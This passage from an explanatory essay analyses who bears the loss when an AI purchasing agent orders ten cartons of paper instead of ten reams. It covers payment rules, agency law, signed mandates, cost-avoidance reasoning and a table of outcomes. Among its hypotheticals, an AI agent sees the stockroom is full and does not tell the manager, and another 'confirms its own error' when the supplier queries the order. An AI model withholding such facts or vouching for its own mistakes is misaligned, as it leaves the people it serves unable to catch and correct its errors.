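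These protections mostly cover people acting outside their trade or business, so the office would have to rely on its contract. Regulators could still act if a provider's errors were frequent. Stern and Greenwood expect that American state attorneys general might investigate such errors as unfair or deceptive practices, for example if a company advertised its shopping assistant as reliable but knew that it often bought the wrong quantity.

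Product liability law will rarely compensate a buyer for unwanted paper. The European Union's new directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies can't contract out of it. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not for purely financial loss. American courts usually apply a similar limit to claims over defective products. If the AI agent had turned off the heating and the office's pipes had burst, the manager might have a claim in some American states. The EU directive would still not cover property that she used only for business.

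### Can the provider claim a representative's protection?

The provider might rely on the rule in *Ireland v. Livingston*, which protects a representative who reasonably misreads an ambiguous order. But it would then also have to accept a representative's duties, which a provider that earns an undisclosed commission on cartons could hardly meet.

A company's own terms may prevent it from claiming an agent's protection when a customer complains. If those terms say the company is not her agent, it is claiming the benefit of a relationship it has refused. OpenAI's agreement for businesses contains an express no-agency clause. Loyal Agents, in a survey of four consumer AI products, found no such clause in Anthropic's consumer terms, but it found that all four products shift risk to the user without saying so in a single express clause.

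The provider may not need the rule, though. If its only duty was to take reasonable care, it can argue that the AI agent was careful enough because it chose a reasonable reading. The manager could answer that a careful agent would have asked her what she meant. They would then dispute whether the ambiguity was visible and whether she was available. A court would consider the same questions if the provider were a representative.

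### What the card issuer or bank will do

OpenAI tells users to take purchase errors to their bank or payment provider. That helps if a thief used the card or the supplier charged it twice. It probably won't help with the cartons, because most payment rules deal with whether the user authorised the payment, not whether she got what she wanted.

Under American federal law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, meaning use by somebody without actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A manager who gives an AI agent her card so that it can buy paper has probably given it apparent authority to buy cartons. The rules for debit cards and transfers from personal accounts are harsher on a customer who gives another person her card or code. If that person spends more than she allowed, she is liable until she tells the bank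 that the person may no longer use it. It isn't clear whether an AI agent, or the company that runs it, counts as another person under this rule.

A consumer can also dispute a credit card charge for goods she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and card networks have their own procedures for reversing payments. The supplier can answer a complaint about the cartons by pointing out that they match the order.

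European law comes closer to covering a purchase that the user authorised only in general terms. If a payment goes through the seller, as a card payment does, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks when her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payment was more than she could reasonably have expected. Her past spending is relevant, so a $500 payment would look surprising after twelve payments of $60. But the bank could reply that her AI agent specified exactly $500 when it placed the order. A business can agree with its bank to give up this right.

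Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an investor's report, observes that American protections for disputed payments were written for people and that nobody has settled what counts as an AI agent's valid consent. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, concludes that liability for unwanted purchases is not clearly divided among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer.

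Signed records of the user's instruction could settle some of these disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates". If the user is present, she signs the final basket, with its items and price. Otherwise, she signs conditions such as a price limit in advance, and the AI agent shops within them.

If the manager signed "ten reams, no more than $70", the record would show that nobody had authorised $500. If the supplier received that record with the order, it could no longer claim to be unaware of a limit. Signing an instruction to buy "ten more of the usual, up to $600" would help her much less. It would prove that she wrote those words, which nobody disputed, and the limit she chose for convenience would count as evidence that she expected to spend that much. If she signed the final basket, she would usually bear the loss, because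 she had approved the cartons themselves.

### Who could have avoided it most cheaply?

Under these rules, the office often bears the loss because its contracts assign the loss to it. A different approach, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, places a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This gives people a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

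Typing "reams" would be the manager's cheapest precaution if she knew in advance which word would cause trouble. Because she doesn't, she would have to spell out the pack size, brand, colour and delivery on every order. If that took 50 seconds and her time cost $60 an hour, it would add 83 cents to each order. If the AI agent asked her a question only when the records conflicted, say on one order in twenty, and each question cost her $2, the average would be ten cents an order. On these figures, the provider should bear the loss when its AI agent saw conflicting records and guessed. The comparison assumes that the software can tell which orders are doubtful, and many of the models tested so far did this poorly.

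The result is different in the month of the mailing, when she wants cartons but has told nobody. No affordable software would reveal that, so she should pay for the second delivery.

The supplier may also be able to catch the mistake, since its records show that a customer who spends $60 a month has now ordered $500 of paper. Suppose that a message asking about such an order costs $1, and that one in fifty of these orders is a $440 mistake that the message would catch. Each message would then prevent an average loss of $8.80. Under the principle, the supplier should therefore ask about the order. Contract law doesn't require this, because ten cartons is not odd enough to make a reasonable seller suspect a mistake. The AI agent that placed the order may confirm its own error if it receives the message, so the supplier needs a way to reach the manager.

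Sometimes either party could easily have prevented the loss. If the provider always paid, the manager would have less reason to write clearly, and if she always paid, the provider would have less reason to fix its software. Courts often divide damages according to fault in negligence cases, but contract law usually puts the whole loss on one side. Dividing the loss seems better when the order was unclear and the AI agent should have asked about it. A court that thought the provider was three-quarters to blame would make it pay $330 and leave the office to bear the remaining $110.

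Fairness matters as well as cost avoidance, which can place a loss on somebody who did nothing wrong, or excuse a company that profits from the activity because each customer could have been slightly more careful. There is some fairness in making the provider pay for errors that neither side could reasonably have prevented, since it earns money from the orders that go right. The provider can also spread the cost. If one order in 10,000 went wrong and cost $440, an extra 4.4 cents an order would cover it. Careful customers would then help to pay for careless ones, but few would notice at that price.

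Ability to pay is a weaker reason, because the provider may be a company of three people and its customer a bank. Insurance would help, but Activant Capital reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in November 2025 for permission to exclude liabilities tied to AI agents and chatbots from standard business policies. Activant takes this as a sign that nobody has allocated the liability. It also describes the gap as a market opportunity, so it has some interest in making the gap look large. Insurers that exclude a risk from a standard policy may still sell separate cover for it. But if the provider has neither insurance nor money, its promise to pay is worth little to the manager.

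### Likely loss-bearers

The table applies these rules to several versions of the paper order. "Settled" means that courts have long applied the rule to people, or that a statute covers the point. "Conjecture" means a prediction about AI agents that few courts, if any, have tested. The entries on providers assume that the providers' terms allow recovery, although at present they often would not.

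| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager wrote "ten reams", the AI agent ordered ten cartons, and the supplier noticed nothing odd | The office pays the supplier, then claims from the provider | Office and supplier: largely settled. Provider: conjecture |
| The records supported both readings, and the AI agent made a reasonable choice when it could not ask | The office | Settled for human representatives. Conjecture for AI agents |
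| The records supported both readings, and the AI agent could easily have asked | The office pays the supplier, then shares the loss with the provider | Office and supplier: largely settled. Sharing: conjecture |
| The manager wanted something unusual and gave no sign of it | The office | Settled in principle |
| The AI agent ordered 1,000 cartons, and the supplier should have seen the mistake | The supplier, if the office acts promptly and the other conditions for cancelling are met | Settled for people in American law. What software "should have seen": conjecture |
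| The order to the supplier had two reasonable meanings, and neither side had reason to know of the other's | No contract, so each side bears its own costs | Settled for people. Conjecture for two AI agents |
| The manager forgot that the stockroom was full, and the AI agent had no access to the stock records | The office | Settled |
| The AI agent saw that the stockroom was full and did not tell her | The office pays the supplier, then claims from the provider | Duty to tell her: settled for human representatives. Provider: conjecture |
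| The manager discovered the error and used the cartons anyway | The office | Settled as against the supplier |
| The AI agent accepted an unusual clause in thousands of contracts, and staff used the goods without knowing of it | The company, if suppliers reasonably believed the AI agent could accept the clause. Otherwise uncertain | Conjecture |
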